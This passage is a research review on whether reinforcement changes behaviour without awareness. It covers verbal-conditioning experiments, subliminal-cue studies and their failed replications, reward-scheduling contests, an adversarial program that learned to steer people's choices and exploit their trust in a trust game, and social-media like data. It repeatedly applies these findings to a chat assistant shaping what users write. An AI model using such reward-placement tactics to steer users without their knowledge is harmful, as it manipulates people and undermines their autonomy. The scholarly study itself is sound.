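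If the interview missed 27.5% of the students who had heard the rule, it probably missed some of the others who knew it too. If it missed the same proportion of them and never wrongly classed anyone as aware, the 26 students who reported the rule without a tip imply that about 36 knew it, leaving four unaware students instead of 14. This estimate is rough because the informed students had a reason to keep quiet, and everyone had made up 30 unrewarded sentences just before the interview, which may have led some to doubt or forget what they knew. Still, an experiment that reports a dozen conditioned but unaware people could easily have had only a handful.

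Richman and colleagues pointed out another problem, which weakens the critics' case. Cooperative people may both produce the sentences the experimenter seems to want and tell the interviewer what they noticed, while uncooperative people do neither. Awareness and conditioning would then occur together even if awareness contributed nothing, so a finding that only aware people changed is weaker evidence for the critics than it looks.

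### The case that awareness is necessary

Leftwich, Nawas and Siegel (1969), in *Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, developed an objective test of awareness to avoid the objections to interviews. In their version of the Taffel task, only people who tested as aware improved. They also varied the number of trials, which affected neither how often people gave the rewarded response nor how many became aware. If every reward strengthened the habit a little, people who got more rewards should have given the rewarded response more often. The objective test does not account for differences in cooperation, but the result about the number of trials does not depend on anyone's report.

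Experimenters can also control who is aware. *Experimentally Induced "Awareness" And Change On Personality Measures Following Verbal Conditioning* (1971), a thesis from the University of New Mexico, used four sets of instructions in a task resembling therapy, describing the kind of statement the experimenter wanted, the reward, both or neither. Under reinforcement, people who knew more gave more of the wanted statements. Knowing the rule therefore helps, but whether reinforcement has any effect without that knowledge is a separate question.

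Brewer, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, drew the broadest conclusion. In *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to the rest of the department, Brewer (1972) wrote that there was no evidence for unconscious, automatic conditioning, and that only a theory with concepts such as awareness and expectancy could explain the results. The letter accompanied a paper published in 1974 as "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". Brewer recalled years later that the letter had made the tenure decision very close.

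Brewer denied that rewards work automatically on adults, although the title sounds as if they have no effect at all. On this account, people learn something from a reward and act on it. If Brewer is right, a chat assistant could still change what its users write about, but only among users who had at some point worked out what it was rewarding, even if their idea was only roughly right.

Twenty years later, Shanks and St. John (1994) reviewed several kinds of learning, including conditioning, in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, and also concluded that nobody had satisfactorily established unconscious learning in any of them. They added that people who can't state a rule often remember particular examples instead. In a chat, a user might remember three messages that the assistant called insightful and write more like them, without having a rule to report. Asking her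 to predict which of two new messages would draw more praise might reveal this knowledge even if an interview did not. More recently, Greenwald and De Houwer found unconscious conditioning with cues shown too briefly for most people to see, but not with clearly visible cues, and praise in a chat is clearly visible.

### Separating awareness from behavior

Behaviorists replied that the critics were treating a report about behavior as an explanation of it. In *Verbal concept “Mediators” as simple operants*, Verplanck (1962) argued that stating a rule is itself a behavior that rewards can change like any other. To demonstrate this, Verplanck and Oskamp had students sort picture cards into two piles, one for cards with a single main object and one for cards with more than one. Students in two of the groups stated the rule they were following before placing each card. In one of these groups, the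 experimenter said "right" or "wrong" based on where the card went, and in the other, based only on the stated rule. Once the students had learned the task, the experimenter began saying "wrong" after four out of every ten correct responses.

| What earned "right" | Trials with a stated rule that sorts cards correctly | Trials with the card in the correct pile |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the card | 48.4% | 71.8% |
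| Stating the rule | 94.2% | 76.8% |

Verplanck concluded that the rewards had made the students' behavior diverge from the rules they stated. For example, the students who were told "right" for their placements seem to have sorted far better than they could explain. But there were only two piles, so a student with a useless rule would still be right about half the time. If the students were right on the 48.4% of trials where they had a useful rule and on half of the other 51.6%, they would score 74.2%, slightly more than they achieved. According to Dixon, Dulany showed in 1963 that Verplanck's result was a statistical artifact.

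The other group stated a good rule and then put the card in the wrong pile on about one trial in six, which guessing doesn't explain. They may have disagreed with the experimenter about some pictures, since a rider on a horse could count as one object or two. Either way, these students failed to do what they said they would, whereas unnoticed reinforcement requires people to do something they can't report.

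Dixon and Oakes tried to prevent people from thinking about the rule. In their 1965 experiment, some participants had to name colors during the ten-second pauses of a conditioning task. They conditioned as strongly as participants who had nothing to do during the pauses, but none of Dulany's three measures predicted how strongly they conditioned. Maxwell notes that Hersen found essentially the same thing. One would expect this if rewards work on people who are too busy to look for a pattern, but color naming might also have made the participants forget their hypotheses before the interview.

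Dixon's follow-up, with 160 students, was less favorable to the behaviorists. Each card showed two verbs, and the student chose one and said its past tense. "Good" followed regular verbs for some students and irregular verbs for others. Dixon had found in pilot work that naming a color every two seconds didn't make people less aware, so the colors now came once a second. This time the distraction significantly reduced conditioning, which suggests that at least some of the conditioning depended on having time to think.

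Awareness also seems to depend on how conspicuous the rewarded kind of response is. Kanfer and McBrearty rewarded people for choosing hostile words over neutral ones. Some people conditioned without awareness when the words were mildly hostile, but with intensely hostile words, conditioning was stronger and occurred only with awareness. In a chat, a preference for slightly longer questions might therefore be easier to reinforce unnoticed than a preference for moral problems, though the effect would probably be smaller.

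The best evidence for the behaviorists came much later. In *Reinforcement without awareness*, Lieberman et al. (1998) told people they were in an ESP experiment and had to say which of two words the experimenter was thinking of. The experimenter actually rewarded answers based on how loudly people said them. In two experiments, people shifted toward the rewarded loudness, and under rigorous questioning they reported no connection between their behavior and the outcome. In three further experiments, Lieberman et al. rewarded people for choosing the word with a double letter, and again found learning without awareness.

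The cover story is clever because it gives people something unrelated to the contingency to think about, but it doesn't entirely exclude correlated hypotheses. A person who believes that telepathy works best with confidence might speak more loudly after a success, and would reveal this belief only if asked about confidence. Double letters are less open to this problem, because it is harder to think of a plausible theory of telepathy that favors them.

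The double-letter effect disappeared when the experimenters encouraged people to test irrelevant hypotheses, and when people sat in an uncomfortable chair. Lieberman et al. speculated that people must be relaxed to learn without awareness. If so, someone chatting at home on the sofa is more likely to be reinforced by an AI without noticing than someone debugging a spreadsheet against a deadline, but this is also speculation.

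Removing the urge to solve a puzzle is not enough by itself to produce conditioning without awareness. Smith's (1973) New Mexico master's thesis, *Verbal Operant Conditioning and Response-Reinforcement Contingency Awareness*, described three experiments designed to make such conditioning as likely as possible. Smith avoided putting participants in a problem-solving frame of mind, removed their interaction with the experimenter, and used a visual signal to reward either the length of their responses or certain pronouns. None of the experiments produced conditioning.

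Smith allowed that awareness might always be necessary, but also that something else might have prevented the conditioning. An ineffective reward is an obvious possibility. Taffel had tried both "good" and a flash of light as rewards in the 1950s, and the flash had no effect. Bulgarella, in *The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning*, had objected that earlier experiments used weak reinforcers. With stronger ones, Bulgarella found that aware and unaware people did equally well on a recall test. An experiment in which nobody is conditioned provides little evidence about whether awareness is necessary, unless the same reward works on people who know the rule.

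### Responses that people could not feel

An experimenter can avoid much of the argument over interviews by reinforcing something that people cannot perceive themselves doing. ABAI's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a blog post from a society of behavior analysts, describes how Ralph Hefferline did this in 1959. Participants heard noise through headphones and wore several electrodes, one of which detected tiny twitches of a thumb muscle. A twitch of the right kind interrupted the noise. These twitches became more frequent while they interrupted the noise and less frequent once they no longer did. Afterwards, the participants said they had done nothing to stop the noise.

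Hefferline gave other participants more information. Some knew that an unspecified response would stop the noise, some knew that the response was a tiny thumb twitch, and some could also see on a display when they had made one. According to ABAI, all the groups performed similarly, so knowing the rule did not appear to help.

Hefferline's result is a serious problem for Brewer, since people who can't feel a response can hardly know that a reward depends on it. They might still have discovered something correlated with it, such as tensing an arm. The larger difficulty is applying the result to language, because people who write a paragraph about a moral dilemma know that they have written it. Hefferline's participants didn't notice the response itself, while a chat user would have to notice both her message and the praise but not the connection between them.

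An experiment by Centers in 1963 was closer to ordinary talk. Hineline (2013) describes it in *The Evolving Behaviorist/Mentalist Disagreements*, a behaviorist's history of the dispute. It took place in the laboratory's waiting room, before participants thought the experiment had started. A confederate first gave noncommittal attention to whatever they said. Later the confederate nodded, agreed or restated their point when they offered an opinion, gave information or asked a question, and for the last ten minutes disagreed or did not respond. Participants offered opinions and information more often during the period of approval and less often after it ended, but their questions did not follow this pattern. Hineline reports that they were unaware that the approval depended on what they said, or even that anyone wanted anything from them.

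People in a waiting room have little reason to look for a rule, and Centers's listener never behaved as strangely as Verplanck's silent friends. But as in Verplanck's experiment, the amount of approval changed along with the contingency. Hineline also argues that cognitive psychologists have since accepted many nonconscious processes and so abandoned the premise of their old criticism. That may be a fair account of the history, but praise might not work unconsciously even if memory does in many ways.

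### Double agents, tapes and a computer

In 1969 two psychologists kept participants from wondering about their own behavior by letting them believe that they were running the experiment. The participant was an interviewer with instructions to reinforce a particular movement in the interviewee. The interviewee was actually the experimenter, who made the movement as a reward whenever the interviewer used one of two verbal prompts. The interviewer would therefore see the supposed conditioning succeed after one prompt and fail after the other.

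The interviewee reversed the interviewer's preference seven times by changing which prompt to reward with the movement. Although the experimenters questioned the interviewer frequently, the interviewer did not notice the changes and had other, irrelevant explanations for why the conditioning seemed to work only some of the time. Frequent questions leave people less time to forget than a final interview does, but they usually also prompt people to look for a pattern. Here, any such search probably focused on the interviewee.

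Chat users are often in much the same position as this interviewer. They try one phrasing after another to get a better answer, so the system's replies can change how they write. They could easily think that they are learning to control the system.

However, the interviewee knew which prompt was supposed to increase and might have given it away with a look or a change of posture. A 1970 version replaced the interviewee with tape recordings, which removed that possibility. The two participants were again conditioned without noticing.

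A more conventional study had already replaced the experimenter with a computer. In 1966 an IBM 1620 ran a version of the Taffel task on 15 people, who communicated with it through its console typewriter. The program gave the instructions, presented the material, rewarded the target responses and recorded the data. This made it a distant forerunner of a chatbot that gives approval, without an experimenter's tone of voice or hopes for the outcome. The researchers assessed awareness by interview and by a performance criterion. The performance criterion doesn't rely on what people are willing to say, but it can't by itself distinguish someone who knows the rule from someone whom the rewards have changed without their noticing. The results agreed with those of earlier experiments.

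Agreement with earlier experiments does little to show whether awareness is necessary, and a sample of 15 people is too small to settle the question. If about two thirds of them worked out the rule, as in Richman's experiment, only five were unaware. If the rewards had no effect on those five, and each was equally likely to show more or less of the rewarded behavior, at least four would show more of it 19% of the time. All five would have to show an increase for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

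Repeated reversals can make up for a small sample when the claim is about one person. If the interviewer's preference had moved at random, with an even chance of going the intended way each time, the chance of seven successes in a row would be 1 in 128. That is decent evidence that this interviewer was responding to the movements. But the procedure did not work equally well on everyone, and if the experimenters tried it on ten people, the chance of at least one such run by luck would be about 7.5%.

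The double-agent experiments are much less informative about how common the effect is. Two successes out of two would happen about one time in 20 even if only 22% of people were susceptible. Negative results have the same limitation. Even if 14% of people were susceptible, an experiment with 20 unaware people would find no change in any of them about one time in 20. Among a million users of a chat system, 14% would be 140,000 people.

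## Laboratory tests of choice, with unseen cues and with rewards placed by algorithms

Interviews leave doubt about what people noticed. In simple choice tasks, experimenters can avoid some of that doubt by hiding the cue that predicts a reward, so that people can't notice the connection. This tests whether people can learn from rewards without awareness. Other experimenters have left everything in view and let a computer program decide where the rewards go, to see how strongly rewards can steer people toward one option, whatever they notice.

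### Cues that nobody could see

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, had 20 people gamble for money in a brain scanner. Each trial had three steps:

1. An unfamiliar symbol appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds, with a scrambled image before and after it to mask it.
2. A question mark gave the person three seconds to press a button or leave it alone. For half of the people, pressing was a gamble and not pressing was safe. For the other half it was the reverse.
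3. The screen showed the result. The gamble won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and did nothing after a third. The safe response never won or lost anything.

The participants knew that the gamble depended on a hidden symbol, and the researchers encouraged them to follow their intuition. Someone who always gambled or chose at random would break even, but people won £7.50 on average. If each symbol came up 40 times in a session, the paper's figures imply that they took about 24 of the 40 winning gambles and avoided about 23 of the 40 losing ones, for a profit of £7.50 per session out of a possible £40. By the end, about 63% of their responses were correct. When the researchers finally showed the symbols unmasked, people preferred the winning symbols to the losing ones, although nobody recognized any.

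To check that the masks worked, the researchers flashed two masked symbols three seconds apart and asked people whether they looked different. People were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers chose this question because someone might learn from a fragment of a flash without recognizing the symbol, and anyone who could see that fragment should be able to tell two flashes apart. But comparing two flashes across three seconds may be harder than reacting to one, so people could fail the test and still see enough to learn a little. The researchers also excluded two people who could describe parts of the symbols. Both had won unusually large amounts, so seeing even part of a symbol seems to have helped a lot.

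The psychologist Lina Skora and colleagues have since tried several times to replicate the result. In *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2020) planned a registered replication, in which a journal accepts the plan before the results are known. The first experiment would follow the original design, and a second, with better methods, would go ahead only if the first succeeded. The FORRT replication database's entry on the original paper, *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, lists the outcome, published in 2023, as a failure.

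Other experiments gave unconscious learning a better chance. Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, first used a more sensitive version of the masked task, with exposure times adjusted to each person. They then hid the cue with continuous flash suppression, in which a flashing pattern shown to one eye keeps people from consciously seeing a picture shown to the other. The picture can stay there while the person acts and receives the reward, so the brain doesn't have to connect them across a delay. This second experiment also replaced money with a reward that, like food, people don't have to learn to value. Participants learned nothing in either experiment.

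*Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning* looked for signs of learning in people's heart rates. When the cues were visible, people's hearts slowed after wrong choices but not after right ones. When the cues were masked, heart rate did not differ between right and wrong choices, and people again showed no learning.

*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) tested whether people can use what they have learned about a cue when they are no longer aware of seeing it. Participants learned about two symbols in plain view for 70 trials, and then the same symbols were masked for another 70. They learned the visible symbols very well but failed to use that knowledge once the symbols were masked. The masked symbols were pale grey, which allowed the researchers to show them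 for roughly a quarter of a second at first, much longer than in the 2008 study. The failure therefore wasn't simply due to very short exposures, although a faint symbol also gives the brain less information.

In *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025) tested whether masked cues can trigger habits, which people often act on without thinking. They trained people to take or pass up pictures of ice cream when particular symbols appeared, showing each symbol about 100 times. They then changed which ice creams were worth points, so that the trained response was sometimes wrong. When people could see the symbols, they made more mistakes where the old habit conflicted with the correct response. When the symbols were masked, the 75 people in the analysis showed neither the old habits nor the new correct responses.

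### How an experiment can show that nothing happened

When an experiment finds no effect, there may be none, or the experiment may have been too small or too noisy to detect it. The usual significance test can't distinguish these two cases. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers measured learning with d′, a score that is zero when people respond to both symbols in the same way and rises as they get better at telling them apart. It averaged 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones. For the masked symbols, p = 0.357, which means that an average at least this high would occur about 36% of the time if nobody had learned anything. It might also be common if people had learned something, but the p-value doesn't measure how common.

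A Bayes factor compares the two possibilities directly:

$$B = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{people learn})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{nobody learns})}$$

By convention, a B above 3 counts as evidence for learning, one below about a third as evidence against it, and anything in between as inconclusive. For the masked symbols B was 0.06, so the data were about 17 times more likely if nobody was learning than if people were. Skora and colleagues kept recruiting people until the result for each kind of symbol was conclusive either way.

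If the masked scores had averaged 0.26, with a standard error of 0.7 instead of 0.07, the p-value would have been the same, but B would have been about 0.5. The data would then have been only twice as likely without learning as with it, which is too little evidence to tell whether learning occurred.

The top half of the fraction depends on how much learning one expects if there is any. Skora and colleagues assumed that small effects were more likely than large ones, and set the scale of the likely effects at 1.79, based on an earlier experiment with visible cues. They had originally planned to use 0.7, roughly the effect reported in 2008, but dropped it when that effect failed to replicate. Changing the plan is not ideal, but it makes little difference. With a scale of 0.7, B would be about 0.15, and the researchers report that the evidence still counts against learning for any scale down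 to 0.32.

The experiments give good evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in 2008, but not against a much smaller one. The masked result is compatible with a d′ of up to about 0.17, at which people would choose correctly about 53% of the time. Most of the experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers, so an independent replication would be more informative than another by the same people.

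### Experiments that did find an effect

*Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) used arrows instead of unfamiliar symbols. An arrow pointing left or right appeared for 10 milliseconds, followed shortly by a mask, and the person then accepted or declined a gamble. One direction always meant a win and the other a loss. The 21 people in the analysis came to accept about 65% of the winning gambles and 40% of the losing ones. Their d′ for learning was 0.449, and 13 of them individually did reliably better than chance.

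A new group of 22 people learned nothing when an oval flashed on the opposite side of the screen from the arrow just before the arrow appeared. Mastropasqua and Turatto concluded that people must attend to a cue to learn from it, even if they can't see it. They acknowledged that the oval might instead have made the mask more effective, so that people's brains received less information about the arrow.

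*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) describes a problem with the way they selected their participants. Scores on a test of awareness depend partly on luck, so if researchers keep only the people who score near zero, some of those people will have seen the cues a little but been unlucky on the test. They won't usually be as unlucky on the learning task, so they will seem to have learned from cues they couldn't see. This regression to the mean can produce the appearance of an unconscious effect where none exists.

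Mastropasqua and Turatto excluded four of their 25 participants because those four could tell the arrows apart. The remaining 21 had an average d′ of 0.08 on the visibility test, but the average for all 25 works out at about 0.17. Some of the remaining 21 may therefore have seen something too. The exclusions alone probably don't explain the result, because even 0.17 is far below the learning score of 0.449. But people had money at stake only during the gambles, so they may have looked harder then than during the visibility test.

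The same bias makes the failures to find unconscious learning more convincing. In the 2024 experiment, Skora and colleagues excluded 12 of 38 people for being aware of the symbol too often, and removed the trials on which the remaining people saw it. If that kind of selection tends to create false evidence of unconscious learning, it is unlikely to explain why they found none.

*Unconscious Conditioning*, by Greenwald and De Houwer, has the strongest positive evidence, though for a different effect. The evidence is stronger partly because De Houwer was a skeptic who agreed to be an author only if the effect could be reproduced in his own laboratory in Ghent. People sorted words as pleasant or unpleasant, or names as male or female, under heavy time pressure. Just before each word, a meaningless string of consonants flashed behind a mask. One string always preceded words of one category, and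 another preceded words of the other. When the researchers later broke this pattern, people made more errors on the words that no longer matched their strings.

The participants had learned a link between two things on the screen, as Pavlov's dogs learned to link a signal with food, but nobody had rewarded them for choosing anything. Learning such a link without awareness does not necessarily mean that a reward can change people's choices without their awareness, because choosing requires them to connect a cue, an action and a result. The effect also occurred when the word began only 75 milliseconds after the string began. The interval was 375 milliseconds for the clearly visible strings, which conditioned only people who had noticed the pattern.

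### Hiding the rule instead of the cue

In a chat, users can see the AI's approval but may not notice what it depends on. Experiments that hide the cue test something much more demanding, so neither their failure nor a success could show whether people overlook patterns in rewards they can see.

A 2022 experiment with 211 people in the analysis came closer by hiding only the rule. People memorized strings of letters such as VVTRVM and then picked each one out from a pair. The strings came from two artificial grammars, sets of rules about which letters can follow which. Correct answers earned a point and a pleasant picture if the string came from one grammar, and a neutral picture if it came from the other. The experimenters didn't mention the grammars until later, when people had to choose which of two new strings was more likely to earn a reward.

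Participants chose correctly 53.4% of the time. After each choice, they said whether they had guessed, followed an intuition or a sense of familiarity, or used a rule or a memory.

| Stated basis for the choice | Share of choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16% | 48.7% |
| Intuition or familiarity | 53% | 54.1% |
| Rule or memory | 31% | 52.7% |

Only the choices based on intuition or familiarity were reliably better than chance. People seem to have sensed which strings were promising without being able to say why. A chat user might similarly feel that one way of phrasing things tends to get praise, without knowing what in the wording prompts it. When people thought they were purely guessing, there was no sign that the earlier rewards helped them.

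The effect was small, and the rewards during training depended on which string appeared, not on what the person chose. People also preferred one of the grammars. Those whose rewarded grammar was the preferred one chose correctly 58% of the time, and the others 49%. With equal numbers in each group and no learning, the average should have been 50%, so this preference doesn't explain the overall result. But it shows that a slight preference for certain letters can outweigh the effect of the rewards.

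### Placing a fixed number of rewards

Other experiments test how much the timing of rewards influences people who can see both options and every reward they get. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a competition to measure this influence. A participant chooses between two buttons 100 times and learns after each choice whether it earned a reward. The designer schedules the rewards to get the participant to choose one button, the target, as often as possible. The rules require exactly 25 rewards on each button, so the designer cannot simply put them all on the target.

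The designer can still exploit the fact that people see only the result of the button they choose and don't find out if a reward is waiting on the other. One intuitive schedule puts all the target button's rewards at the beginning, to make a good first impression, and all the other button's rewards at the end, when the participant may have stopped trying it. Dan and Loewenstein call this intuitive approach choice architecture. In choice engineering, the designer uses a mathematical model of how people learn and searches among about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules for the one that should work best on that model.

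A common model, called Q-learning, gives each button a value and updates it after each choice:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

Here *Q* is the value of the chosen button, *r* is 1 if it paid out and 0 if it didn't, and *α* is the learning rate. *r* − *Q* is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the result was than expected. Pessiglione and colleagues used the same rule to model their gamblers, and the learning rate that fitted best was 0.1. They also found that activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area involved in learning from rewards, correlated with the model's values and prediction errors, though this is hard to interpret now that the behavioral result has failed to replicate.

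Suppose that both buttons start at zero, the learning rate is 0.1, and someone chooses button A three times.

| Trial | Reward on A | Reward on B | Value of A afterwards | Value of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | No | Yes | 0.1 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.09 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.181 | 0 |

The designer used up one of B's rewards on the second trial without benefiting B. Withholding A's reward on that trial took only 0.01 from A, while each reward added about 0.1. So a designer who has got someone interested in A can reward that choice less often for a while and save rewards for later.

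A second formula turns these values into choices:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_A - Q_B)/\beta}}$$

The constant *β* sets how randomly the person chooses. Pessiglione and colleagues fitted a value of 0.9, which gives a 55% chance of choosing A after the three trials.

Dan and Loewenstein tried several reward schedules on simulated Q-learners. Fixed schedules are the same for every learner, while adaptive ones respond to each learner's choices. Some schedules were designed for a competing model of choice called CATIE.

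| Schedule | Share of choices that went to the target |
|---|---|
| Fixed, from intuition about first impressions | 55% |
| Fixed, designed for Q-learning | 64% |
| Adaptive, designed for Q-learning | 70% |
| Fixed, designed for CATIE | 53% |
| Adaptive, designed for CATIE | 52% |

A model-based schedule thus beats intuition if the model is right, but can do worse if it is wrong. This is expected when the simulated learner follows the same model the designer used. The competition was meant to show whether it also holds for people.

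### Results with people

The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, each paired with one schedule. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK (2025), the best schedule was based on CATIE, the model whose schedules had worked badly on simulated Q-learners. If so, Q-learning probably does not describe very well how people choose in this task.

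*Behind RaCaS*, written by one of the competitors, gives a different account. It describes an adaptive program that two doctoral students designed around a psychological idea. The program led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time, reportedly more than any other entry, fixed or adaptive. The same team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and was not significantly worse than the winning fixed schedule. The two accounts are compatible if Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein based their conclusion on the fixed schedules. Even then, the advantage of the mathematical approach over good intuition seems to have been small.

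The idea behind RaCaS (short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick") came from people who tried the team's earlier schedules and kept saying they had figured out the logic. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* explains that the program gives people rewards in a regular pattern, at intervals that grow from one choice to four, as long as they keep choosing the target. If they try the other button, the program suspends the pattern. The designers think people stayed with the target because they enjoyed being able to predict what would happen.

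That may be right, but people had a more ordinary reason to stay with the target. Both buttons had 25 rewards, but people did not necessarily collect equal numbers from each. Suppose someone chooses the target 70 times and collects 20 rewards, and chooses the other button 30 times and collects three. The target has rewarded 29% of this person's choices and the other button 10%, so the contingency, ΔP, is 0.19. Choosing the target more often is then a sensible response to the evidence, even though the program arranged that evidence. *Behind RaCaS* lists reinforcement among the explanations that further work has to separate from predictability and a sense of control.

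### A program that learned to steer

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a program learn the tactics. They first trained a neural network on data from 484 people who had done the two-button task, so that it could predict a person's next choice from the previous choices and rewards. Then they trained a second program, the adversary, to place rewards for this simulated person, and rewarded the adversary whenever the simulated person chose the target. The adversary had the same limit of 25 rewards on each button, but it could train on the simulation far more often than would have been practical with people.

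Finally, the trained adversary placed rewards for 157 people recruited online, who earned a cent for each reward they collected. The neural network tracked each person's choices and passed information about them to the adversary. People chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the simulated person.

In simulations, the adversary usually began with a run of rewards on the target button. Once the simulated person had settled on that button, the adversary rewarded it only occasionally, and placed the other button's rewards on trials when the person was unlikely to choose it. If the person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. A simulated person who tried the other button and got nothing also tended to return to the target on the next trial, so the adversary used that trial to place a reward on the other button, where it would probably be missed.

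These tactics depended on a good model of people, so a program needs data about how people respond before it can steer them this well. The adversary trained on human data got a simulated Q-learner to choose the target only 55.2% of the time. Another adversary, trained on Q-learners, got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but the simulated human only 58.1%. This fits the competition's apparent finding that schedules designed for Q-learning were not the best ones for people.

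Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key for most shapes but not for a rare one. The adversary could only decide when the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see how anyone responded. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. This wasn't reinforcement, since the adversary controlled no rewards.

The other was a ten-round investment game. In each round a person received 20 units and could send some to the adversary, which received three times that amount and chose how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned generous amounts at first, which encouraged people to invest more, and then returned less and less until it returned nothing in the last round. Another adversary, trained to equalize final earnings, produced a smaller gap between its earnings and its partners' than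 either the earnings-maximizing adversary or one that repaid at random. The same method can therefore steer people toward outcomes that are good for them as well as bad ones.

### What the participants noticed

The competition and the adversary experiments are evidence that people were steered, but they don't show whether people noticed. Dezfouli and colleagues describe no questions about awareness in their paper or its supplement. When they write that the adversary used up rewards "without subjects noticing", they mean rewards on a button that the person didn't choose, which were never shown on the screen. The published descriptions of the competition mention no test of awareness either, and *Behind RaCaS* suggests including participants' own reports in future research.

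Many participants may well have noticed that one button gave them more rewards. It usually did, so they would have been responding deliberately to a real contingency. The remarks that inspired RaCaS suggest that some people also looked for a pattern and thought they had found one. Participants probably didn't know that the two buttons had equal numbers of rewards, or that a program was placing those rewards to influence them.

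A future experiment could separate these kinds of knowledge by asking people, while they are still choosing, which button is more rewarding and by how much, and then whether the placement of the rewards depends on their choices. A comparison group would answer the same questions after seeing rewards placed at random. If people moved toward the target but said the buttons were equally rewarding, even when the questions could detect slight awareness of a difference, the result would be much closer to unnoticed reinforcement than a 70% preference alone.

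## Field evidence from likes, votes and awards on social media

Social media provides records that laboratories rarely can, of people writing in their own words for years while others approve of some posts and ignore the rest. Researchers have used these records to study how approval affects later posts. They have fairly good evidence that it affects how often people post, but less evidence that it affects what they say. Only a change in content would resemble the example of the woman who writes more and more about moral problems.

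### How often people post

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analyzed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They treated posting like pressing a lever and likes like food. In their model, someone who posts after a gap of length *τ* gets a net reward of

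$$\delta = R - \frac{C}{\tau} - \bar{R}\tau$$

*R* is the number of likes. *C* is the effort of posting, which counts for more when posts are closer together. *R̄* is the person's average rate of reward so far, so the last term stands for the likes the person missed by waiting. If the likes on a post don't depend on the gap, the best gap is √(*C*/*R̄*). Someone whose reward rate quadruples should then post twice as often, and a 1% rise in the rate should shorten the gaps by about 0.5%.

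Real users responded in the same direction, but less strongly. On Instagram, a 1% higher reward rate was associated with 0.34% shorter gaps between posts. Gaps were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when a person's modeled reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the difference was between 8% and 18%.

Lindström and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted for 25 minutes. Each meme earned a random number of likes, supposedly from other participants. The number was between 0 and 9 in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. The likes didn't depend on which meme a person chose, so the experiment could change only the timing of posts.

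In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) tested the idea again with 2,696 Twitter users. They registered their analysis plan before applying it to the larger part of the sample. The best model combined reward learning with habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's usual pace, and fitted the data better than Lindström's model. Users tended to post again sooner after a post that got more likes than expected. This model also treats all posts as the same action, whatever they are about.

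The strongest evidence comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Encouraging Online Knowledge Contributions* (Jiang, 2025) describes an experiment there with 12,182 people, in which a randomly chosen group each received one anonymous upvote for a recent answer. The upvote made recipients about 15% more likely to answer another question, and the difference lasted at least four months. The quality of the answers stayed about the same. Recipients also wrote more comments and voted more on other people's posts, but they didn't ask more questions, which is a slight sign that the effect was selective.

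Disapproval can have a similar effect. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied 42 million comments and 140 million votes on four news sites, including CNN and Breitbart. They paired users who had similar histories and whose comments a program rated as similar in quality, but who had received very different shares of upvotes. Users whose comment did well then posted about 20% more frequently than before, those whose comment did badly posted about 30% more frequently, and those who got no feedback posted about 15% less frequently. Cheng and colleagues write in their abstract that positive feedback doesn't encourage authors to write more, which fits these figures only if they mean compared with negative feedback.

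If votes caused these changes, downvotes reinforced commenting, much as "huh-uh" increased some kinds of words in Greenspoon's experiment. Jiang reports that a 2023 study by Deolankar and colleagues found that negative feedback can increase commenting on Reddit too.

### What people say

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied moral outrage, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program to recognize outrage and applied the program to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. These people had all tweeted about either Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court or a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane.

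If a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage on that user's next day of tweeting. Someone who normally posts ten outraged tweets a day would post 10.2 or 10.3. This effect is far smaller than the near doubling of opinions that Verplanck reported within ten minutes, but much easier to believe. Brady and colleagues point out that small effects could add up over time, or among people with large followings.

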